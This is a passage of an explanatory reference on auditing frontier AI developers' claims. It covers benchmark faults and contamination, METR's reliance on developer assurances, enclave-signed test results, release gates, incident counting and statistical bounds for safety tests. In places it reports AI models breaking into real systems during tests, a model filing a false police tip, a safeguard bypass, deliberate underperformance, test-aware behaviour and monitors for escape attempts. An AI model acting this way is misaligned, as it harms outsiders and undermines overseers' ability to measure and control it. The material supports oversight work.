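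The marking was part of the trouble. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that gave the function another name would fail. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6% on the full set, and the best score was already 80.9%.

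GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail it had learned in training from the software's later release notes. This is contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers.

To find out how often models had already seen the test problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them recall it. A judging model rated how much they revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original repair or specific wording from the problem in some cases. An auditor could use the same method on any public test. Finding no recall would be weaker evidence than finding some, since a model might benefit from having seen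 a problem without being able to recite it.

OpenAI competes with the other two companies on such tests, but it published the evidence against its own model too. It also admitted a second mistake and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, which leaves about 512 sound ones. The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so at least 75 or so of the passes must have come on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

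These faults matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, while contamination and lax tests make it look more capable, and these errors may not cancel out.

Safety scores can be contaminated too. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credited the gain to new training techniques. An auditor would want to know whether that training had included the same requests or close copies, and could write new ones to see whether the improvement held.

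### Reading the logs, rerunning the test, or building another

An auditor can inspect the developer's records, repeat the test (which accountants call reperformance), or build a new one. Each method can miss faults that another would catch.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting logs | The wrong model version, undisclosed prompts, missing runs, marking errors | Altered logs; flaws in the design of the test |
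| Reperformance | Scores that don't come out again; mistakes in running the test | Flaws that are repeated with the test, such as those in SWE-bench Verified |
| Building a new test | Contamination, narrow coverage, weak elicitation | Errors in the developer's own figure |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors usually repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. To do this, they may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking rules, which are often hard to get. Even then, the score will vary somewhat by chance, and how much depends on the number of runs.

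Repeating all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs at Zero Energy might cost only about $2,000 in computing, since the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Building a comparable network would be much harder, so an auditor would probably want to borrow AISI's. If the router fault were still in place, the model would get the same unintended help and might well succeed in all 12 runs again.

Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a separate test. On the hard challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, the model succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports AISI's broader finding that the Astra models are much better at hacking than Sol was, but an auditor could not use it to check whether AISI had counted its runs correctly.

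Reports sometimes draw unsound conclusions from sound figures. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support that conclusion. Repeating the tests would not have shown this, because the weakness was in the reasoning.

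### What METR takes on trust

Outside evaluators often have to rely on the developer for facts they cannot observe. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

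METR's report on Codex-Max three months later sets out OpenAI's assurances in detail. METR had not independently verified them and assumed they were true.

| What OpenAI told METR | What could follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The score could be too low, and the model's written reasoning might not reveal why |
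| The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training | METR could have missed a sudden jump, including in the ability to underperform on purpose |
| It had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and knew of no evidence contradicting the core results | The model could be far more capable in OpenAI's hands than in METR's |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | The model could have had an easy chance to tamper with evidence or weaken security |

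METR projected that time horizons at OpenAI would be no more than about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and argued that horizons below 20 hours were too short for the dangers it was assessing. Suppose the third assurance was false, and OpenAI had kept back a technique that made the model's horizon one and a half times as long. If growth otherwise followed the same path, the projection would have passed 20 hours. METR's argument would then no longer have covered the model, though this would not prove the model dangerous.

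An auditor with enough access could check some of these assurances directly, for example by reading the training records or the list of systems the model could enter. The assurance that OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence is harder to check. The auditor could search internal test results and interview staff, but would still depend partly on a written representation.

METR's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced estimates from 11 to more than 270 hours, so it relied on scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. If the shared scores were wrong, METR would have mainly the trend as evidence, and the trend cannot show whether a particular model has departed from it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it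 warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

For its September 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, mainly to judge how far the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its system card, Anthropic described outside testing as "consistent with" its own finding about the pace of research, a weaker claim than saying that METR had confirmed it.

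When an evaluator has deeper access, readers can rely less on trust in the developer, but they have to trust the evaluator instead. METR saw much more internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and to state whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that evidence supports the conclusion, but they cannot weigh much of it themselves.

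### Signatures from hardware

Computer hardware can provide some of the evidence that evaluators now take on trust. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses enclaves to sign a safety test's result. It works in five steps:

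1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both, which the developer and the auditor check before sending anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them. The auditor never gets the weights, and the developer never sees the questions.
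4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score. The chip signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and this record goes into a public log.
5. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the log. A signature on each reply ties it to the model that the auditor tested.

The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion parameters. To fit the model into memory, the team compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. The comparison run on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models, used the uncompressed version.

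| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also report a ratio of 21.7, which compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. For the invented Model X test, generating 10,000 replies of 300 tokens each would take one enclave about 19 days and cost about $174. The GPU would take about four hours and cost less than $4. The money is trivial for a frontier developer, but the delay could matter before a launch. A frontier model would also be far too large for the prototype.

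Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but they did not build that version. When they wrote, a model could not be split across several of these GPUs, so it had to fit on one.

Compression creates a further problem for the auditor because the enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, though a smaller limit on text length accounts for part of the gap. If customers use the full model, the signed score was measured on a different version.

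Everyone involved must also trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from more than one company would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make the weights or the questions easier to steal, since a thief would need to break only one enclave.

A zero-knowledge proof requires no special hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each test question, it then produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights gave the stated answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof can also cover the final score if the calculation includes the program that marks the answers. Schnabl and colleagues describe an existing system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than their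 own approach. Even at a thousandth of the GPU's speed, the four-hour Model X test would take more than five months.

Both techniques can prove that a particular model produced a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. A developer could obtain a valid signature for a SWE-bench Verified score even if it was affected by the faulty tests and remembered answers. The signature also wouldn't reveal weak elicitation, a misleading marking rule, or a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. Unless the rules require every run to appear in the public log, the developer could test five versions and publish only the record for the best one. If the enclave contains only the model, the proof doesn't cover the filters and instructions that surround it in the finished product.

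An auditor can compare two services without the developer's help, such as the one an evaluator tested and the one customers use. Because models answer with some randomness, the auditor sends the same prompts to both many times and compares how often each reply appears. Suppose one service answers "Name an animal" with "cat" 60 times in 100, and the other does so 35 times in 100. If both were running the same model in the same way, a gap that large would appear less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The auditor would use many prompts and adjust for the number of comparisons, since a few will show large gaps by chance.

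A clear difference shows that something has changed, but the change could be in the weights, the system prompt, a filter or the degree of compression. A match is weaker evidence, because the services could still differ on subjects that the auditor didn't try, such as help with weapons. A developer that recognised the auditor's account could also send that account's requests to the approved model and everyone else's to a different one. The auditor can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and repeating the comparison at unannounced times.

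## Checking safety measures and incident counts

Auditors can often rerun a test, but to check whether a safety measure was operating in the past, such as whether a monitor was on last March, they depend mostly on the records it left. Incident counts are even harder to check, because the most important errors in them are omissions of incidents that nobody recorded.

### Design and operation

A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when everyone follows it. It operates effectively if people did follow it throughout the period the claim covers. For example, if a company requires its head of safety to approve every model but shows that person only a one-page summary, the control is poorly designed even if nobody ever skips the approval. A well-designed control still operates ineffectively if engineers bypass it whenever they are in a hurry.

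SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on information systems, come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six to twelve months. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that auditors of large online platforms in the EU must likewise consider both the design and the "execution" of measures to reduce risk.

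### A release gate, worked through

A developer might claim, "From January to June, we released no model until the head of safety had approved it in writing." This kind of control is called a release gate.

To assess the design, the auditor reads the rule and follows one release from start to finish. The rule needs to state whether "model" includes a fine-tuned version or a change to a filter, and what evidence the head of safety must see. The auditor also finds out whether anyone could release a model without approval. If the deployment software requires an approval code, the auditor can use a test copy of the system to try releasing a dummy model without one, and can ask who holds the emergency override.

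To assess whether the safety measure operated throughout the six months, the auditor needs a list of every release in that period. The list should come from the deployment system, because the safety team's file of approvals omits any release that nobody approved. If there were 30 releases, the auditor can check them all and avoid the uncertainty of a sample.

| What the auditor compares | What counts as an exception |
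|---|---|
| Time of approval and time of release, both from system logs | The approval came after the release |
| The signature and the list of people allowed to sign | A deputy signed without written authority |
| The hash of the approved model and of the released one | Someone changed the model after approval |
| The test report and the list of required tests | A required test was missing or unfinished |
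| The conditions of the approval and the settings at launch | A filter that the approval required was off |

In this example, 28 releases pass and two fail. The company released one model two days before approving it, and nobody can find an approval for the other. For each failure, the auditor records what should have happened, what did happen, how long the model was in use, why it happened and who knew. The failure stays in the record even if the company fixed the problem the next day. Some auditors publish these details. For example, the audit report that X (2025) released under EU law has an appendix listing each test, its date and its result.

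The late approval shows that the claim is false as written, and that for two days the public used a model that nobody had yet accepted responsibility for. It does not show that the model was dangerous, since the update may have been harmless. The missing approval also counts as a failure because, even if the head of safety gave it, the developer cannot show that the gate worked.

How much more the auditor needs to check depends on the cause of the failure. If the head of safety was ill and had no deputy, the auditor might look only at other absences. If engineers had discovered that labelling a release a "minor update" let them skip the gate, the auditor would have to examine every release with that label. One case of an executive knowingly overriding the head of safety is worse than several late forms, because the executive could do it again and may also have signed the letter of representations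 to the auditor.

As with a misreported test score, the developer can still get an unmodified opinion if it corrects its claim, in this case to "the head of safety approved 28 of our 30 releases in advance". The gate would still be ineffective even if a separate monitor might have limited the harm from the other two releases.

When controls are too weak to rely on, auditors check the outcomes directly, which is called substantive testing. For the release gate, they would check whether each released model had met the company's safety thresholds. This is common in the EU platform audits. KPMG, which performs such audits itself, found in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) that auditors never considered the controls at Zalando, an online shop, sufficient to support an opinion.

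### Incidents that are not on the list

An auditor can fairly easily check that a listed incident happened by tracing it back to the transcript, the alert and the emails about it. To check that the list is complete, the auditor has to start from other records and see whether each sign of trouble in them appears in the count and, if not, why not. Useful records include alerts that staff closed as harmless, logs of outgoing network traffic, support tickets, complaints from outsiders, and letters from the legal department to companies that a model may have harmed.

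The count is wrong if the auditor finds any unlisted incidents in this search, but even if they find none, there may be some in places they didn't look.

Completeness also depends on the definition of an incident. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July took place across six test runs. Four of the six were attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 on one company's website, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Both counts are correct, but a company that switched from counting runs to counting incidents would, in this case, halve its reported total without any improvement in safety.

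Social media companies have had to write detailed rules for counting the content they remove. Meta's are in the appendix to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). Meta counts a removed Facebook post with four photos as five pieces of content, one for the post and one for each photo, but counts a removed Instagram post with four photos as one.

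A rate also needs a suitable denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. Anthropic included only runs in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet. Adding a million runs on machines that couldn't connect to it would have lowered the rate to about one in 380,000 without making anything safer. An auditor should check that every item in the denominator could have produced an incident.

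### How much the company could see

AI developers' monitoring has been incomplete, so incident counts based on it may be too low. The counts can also rise when incidents have not become more common. A company that has 40 incidents a year but monitors only half of its model use might report 20. If it monitors all of its model use the next year, it might report 40, and a reader who saw only the counts would conclude that safety had got worse. The signed statement should therefore give the monitoring coverage for each period next to the count.

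Some figures do not show poor detection at all. Meta's "proactive rate" is the share of content it found before any user reported it, out of all the content it acted on. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook, and the rate was 95.9%. If Meta and its users had missed another 17.4 million pieces, the published rate would still have been 95.9%, although Meta would have found only about 48% of all the hate speech before a user reported it.

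Meta also publishes an estimate of prevalence, the share of all views that are of prohibited content, which depends less on detection. It samples views and has at least two people judge each one, with a third to settle disagreements. An AI developer could sample and judge transcripts in the same way. The method works well for common problems, but a sample would probably contain no examples of a problem that occurs once in 47,000 runs.

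### A false tip found two months late

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended model actions shows how an honest count can be wrong. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it might have information about a case.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model made it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic wrote that this and the other incidents in the report had "minimal real-world impact".

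The earliest a director could have signed a count of such actions for July was August 1. That count would have been at least one too low, and nobody at Anthropic would have known until September 28. An auditor who asked the police would probably have learned nothing. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them, and only then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. An auditor can learn much more by giving outsiders a date and asking them to search than by asking them whether anything went wrong.

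Whether the false tip counts as an incident also depends on the definition. Anthropic's instructions, as The Pulse of NH describes them, barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it from submitting forms. The company could argue that the tip was not an incident if the term means that a model broke an explicit instruction, but the tip clearly counts if the term means an unintended action that affected a real outsider.

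The break-ins disclosed in July were also discovered late. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic didn't begin the review that found them until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A count of break-ins for April to June, signed in mid-July, would have been zero. State reporting deadlines don't solve this problem because they start when a developer learns of an incident.

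One remedy is to put two dates in the statement, as in "As of October 31, we knew of 21 incidents that took place between July and September." The company can then publish corrections and use its own record of delays to estimate how many more incidents will turn up. Insurers make similar estimates for accidents that have happened but haven't been claimed for yet. If one month after a quarter ends the company usually knows of 14 incidents, and it eventually finds 20, it has found about 70% by then. When it knows of 21 at that point, it can expect a final total of about 30. This assumes that the company keeps searching in the same way, so the estimate would have failed at Anthropic in 2026, when the search grew from about 141,000 test runs to 481 million transcripts.

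### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing from the records. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. An auditor can use two separate sources of incident reports instead of two catches.

Suppose a developer's monitor finds 60 incidents, staff report 40, and 12 appear in both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 incidents that staff reported, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.30 = 200.

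| | Staff reported it | Staff did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found it | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Monitor missed it | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The developer knows of 88 different incidents (12 + 48 + 28), so the estimate implies that neither source recorded another 112. Because the overlap is small, chance could shift the estimate considerably, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265 for the total. Mistakes in matching the two lists would also change the estimate. If four of the 12 matches were really separate incidents that looked alike, the overlap would be 8 and the estimate would rise to 300.

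The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that staff are equally likely to report an incident whether or not the monitor caught it. This is often untrue. For example, staff may have reported 6 of the 12 shared incidents only because they had seen the monitor's alerts. Staff would then have found 34 incidents on their own, including the other 6 shared incidents, and the estimate would become 60 × 34 ÷ 6 = 340.

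Even if the staff and the monitor never influence each other, both may detect the same obvious incidents. The next table shows a case where the true total is 280 incidents.

| | Obvious incidents | Subtle incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Monitor found | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Staff reported | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| In both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Anyone looking only at the last column would again calculate 200 incidents and miss 80. Calculating each group separately gives the correct total of 280 (80 + 200), but the auditor has to know which groups to use, and an estimate based on an overlap of two is very unreliable.

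The estimate can also be too high, because staff may not bother to report incidents that the monitor has already flagged, which makes the overlap too small. If there were 12 such cases, staff noticed 52 incidents, 24 of which the monitor also flagged, and the corrected estimate is 60 × 52 ÷ 24 = 130.

People and monitors probably tend to notice the same obvious incidents, so the estimate of 200 is more likely to be too low than too high. No version of the calculation includes incidents that neither source could have detected. An auditor could reasonably attest that the developer knew of 88 incidents and had calculated the estimate correctly, but not that 200 incidents occurred.

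### EY's audit of Meta's figures

Meta promised an independent assessment of its content moderation figures in August 2020, and the accounting firm EY signed one on May 6, 2022. The assessment covered one quarter, October to December 2021. EY concluded with reasonable assurance that Meta had calculated its figures according to its own published definitions.

Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* describes EY's work for Meta. EY inspected records, recalculated figures, looked for unusual patterns and questioned staff, and Meta gave it access to dozens of employees. Meta (2022) says it also computed each figure at least twice, with separate programs, and compared data from the systems that removed content with data from the systems that reported it. Such checks can find removals that were lost between systems, but not posts that Meta never noticed.

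EY stated that it gave no assurance on how Meta identified or labelled prohibited content. Meta reported that 0.02% to 0.03% of content views on Facebook were of hate speech. If Meta's reviewers had wrongly passed half of the hate speech in the sample, the true figure would have been twice as high and EY's opinion would still have been correct. An AI developer could obtain the same kind of opinion on its incident count even if its staff were dismissing real incidents as harmless.

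Meta's summary of the result was also slightly stronger than EY's wording. Sarang wrote that the controls were "suitably designed and operating effectively". EY's opinion sentence mentions only their design, although it refers to a Meta assertion that also covers their operation. The assertion about controls is dated December 31, 2021, so it offers little assurance that they worked in October.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

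The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether they comply with the Act, including its rules on managing risks and publishing moderation figures. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how auditors should work. For each obligation, auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative (Google, 2025).

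Most platforms have failed overall. The counts for 2025 come from KPMG, as do the percentages from which the 2024 numbers follow.

| Overall opinion | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Reports | 19 | 23 |

These results look worse than the findings behind them, because one negative conclusion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. In 2025, 79% of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 15% were positive with comments and only 6% were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The percentages leave out obligations on which auditors could not reach a conclusion.

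Auditors also treated similar situations differently. X had no negative conclusions on any obligation in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion for the same reason. The three overall results therefore reflect the auditors' approaches more than they reflect the platforms.

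The published moderation figures are the nearest equivalent to an AI developer's incident count, and their audit results were fairly poor. In 2025, 22% of auditors' conclusions on the main duty to report these figures were negative, compared with about 31% in 2024. Auditors found published numbers that did not match the company's internal data, and calculation methods that nobody had documented or verified. Some platforms had sent duplicate records of their moderation decisions to the Commission's public database, or had failed to send records at all. Auditors find such errors by comparing two systems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the 19 reports from the first round and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

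Opinions on risk management were more favourable in the first round, partly because the auditors required less of platforms. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that they largely checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure against it. Only X received any negative opinion on its risk management duties. A positive opinion is close to a finding on design and does not show that the measures reduced harm.

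The third round is under way. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on December 1 that some reports had not yet appeared, so there is no complete count of opinions. In one published report, FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. A year after the first finding, Pornhub still refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives, but FTI rejected the argument.

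AI developers will soon experience these audits directly. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Most platforms that joined the list in 2024 published their first audit reports in late 2025. On a similar timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear around the end of 2027, just before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

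## How much assurance a sample of tests gives

An auditor can check all 30 releases that went through a release gate, but nobody can check every reply a model gives to millions of people. Any claim about those replies has to rest on a sample, and fairly simple arithmetic shows the most that a sample of a given size can support.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all requests, and an auditor tests n requests picked at random. Each request has a chance of 1 − p of passing, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

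(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If the true failure rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50 million |
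| 1% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 1,000 |

Even three million clean trials would leave room for 1,000 failures a day in a product that people use a billion times a day.

Auditors of ordinary company controls often test 25 or 60 items. If all 25 pass, the bound is 11.3%, and if all 60 pass, it is 4.9%. These bounds may be good enough for a rule that a manager must sign each invoice, because an occasional lapse does little harm. They are much less reassuring for a monitor meant to stop a model escaping from its test environment, because a monitor that catches all 25 staged escapes could still miss one escape in nine.

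### Testing a filter that should block 99% of attacks

On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", but does not give the number of trials.

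An auditor could confirm with 95% confidence that a safeguard catches at least 99% of attacks by testing it on 299 attacks without a miss. The auditor could also allow one or two misses by running a longer test.

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed | Chance of passing if the filter blocks 99.5% | Chance of passing if it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
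| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A filter that blocks exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. A good filter could easily fail the shortest test through bad luck, but is less likely to fail the longer ones that way. A filter that is only slightly better than 99% will probably fail all three, so a developer that expects to pass needs one that blocks comfortably more than 99%.

Anthropic's figure covers one technique, so the auditor would have to draw the 299 attacks from variations on it, and a pass would not apply to other attacks. A filter that blocked every request would also pass, so a useful attestation would include the false alarm rate, measured on a separate sample of harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier stops harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. An attacker who has even a 1% chance per attempt and makes 100 independent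 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

### Rewording the same question

The formula assumes independent trials, but test writers often take a few scenarios and reword each one many times. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds little information.

Suppose a developer writes 150 scenarios with 20 variants of each, making 3,000 prompts. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3, or 6.7. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 448 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.1% to 0.67%.

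Writing more variants would hardly help. With 150 scenarios and the same correlation, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 500, even with a million variants of each. The developer needs new scenarios, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the number of separate sources central to planning how precise an evaluation will be. Repeated answers to the same question cause a similar problem. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, the correct margin of error can be more than three times the one usually reported. A sample one-ninth the size would give a margin three times as wide.

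An auditor who has seen no failures can't calculate the correlation from the results, because every result is the same. The figure of 0.3 has to come from other evidence, such as results from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to assume that all 20 variants would pass or all would fail. The developer then has only 150 independent trials and a bound of 2%.

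### Failures that the grader misses

A test run may also show no failures because the grader missed them. If the grader recognises only 80% of failures, the auditor must divide the upper bound on the failure rate by 0.8, which raises a bound of 0.1% to 0.125%. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

The auditor can estimate what share of failures the grader catches by slipping known failures in among the replies. If the grader catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but with only 50 examples the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. A cautious auditor would use 66%, which gives a bound of about 0.15% on the failure rate. The planted failures should be as hard to spot as real ones.

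The internal audit of the invented Model X shows how weak a check on a grader can be. The internal auditors re-marked 1,000 replies, including all 10 reported failures, so they checked only 990 of the 9,990 replies marked as refusals. They changed none of those 990 marks. At 95% confidence, up to 28 of the 9,990 could still be undiscovered failures, which would bring the total to 38, nearly four times the published count. To rule out 10 or more undiscovered failures at the same confidence level, the auditors would have to re-mark about 2,600 of the refusals and find no mistakes.

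Graders also flag harmless replies as failures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are real failures, and the grader catches 80% of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless replies. It will flag about 8 real failures and 50 harmless replies, so the raw count would overstate the number of failures about sixfold. A person can easily correct this by reading the 58 flagged replies.

### Moving the finish line

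The number of misses allowed has to be set before the test starts. Otherwise, a developer that sees one miss in 299 attacks, where the rule allows none, could extend the test to 473 attacks and claim a pass under the one-miss rule. If a second miss turned up, it could extend the test again to 628 under the two-miss rule. Each rule on its own gives a filter that blocks 99% of attacks a 5% chance of passing, but moving from one rule to the next raises that chance to about 9%. Further extensions would raise it more.

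A developer can get a similar advantage by measuring many things and publishing only the best results. Suppose it calculates 95% bounds for ten unrelated kinds of harm. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be about 40%. The same applies if the developer tests ten slightly different versions of a filter and submits only the one that passed.

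One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error among the ten measures and hold each to 99.5% confidence. The auditor then needs 528 clean trials to rule out a 1% failure rate, up from 299. This works only if the auditor knows there were ten measures, which is another reason to search the computing records for unreported runs.

These weaknesses add up. The next table starts with a clean run of 3,000 prompts and introduces them one at a time.

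| What the auditor knows about the test | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent prompts and a perfect grader | 0.10% |
| The prompts are 20 variants each of 150 scenarios, with correlation 0.3 | 0.67% |
| The grader also catches only 80% of failures | 0.83% |
| The measure is also one of ten, and the developer chose which to publish | 1.5% |

The developer could truthfully report "no failures in 3,000 tests" in all four cases, although the last bound is about 15 times the first.

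### Scores with some failures

When a test does produce failures, its score needs a range on both sides. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out how evaluators could calculate one with standard statistical tools, including a correction for related questions. The usual formula for a 95% range, where s is the score as a fraction, is:

s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the formula works badly for small samples. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of between 3 and 100 questions, in which they knew the model's true ability. Even with 100 questions, the 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets everything right or everything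 wrong, because the range then has zero width. Miller's correction doesn't help here, since it depends on differences between scores and there are none.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. The exact interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is usually a little wider than necessary. An auditor may well prefer an interval that is slightly too wide to one that is too narrow. The table applies three of these methods to results from earlier in this reference.

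| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in 12 of 12 runs | 100% to 100% | 75.8% to 100% | 73.5% to 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| An invented monitor missed 3 of 20 staged escapes | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
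| Model X complied with 10 of 10,000 harmful requests | 0.04% to 0.16% | 0.05% to 0.18% | 0.05% to 0.18% |

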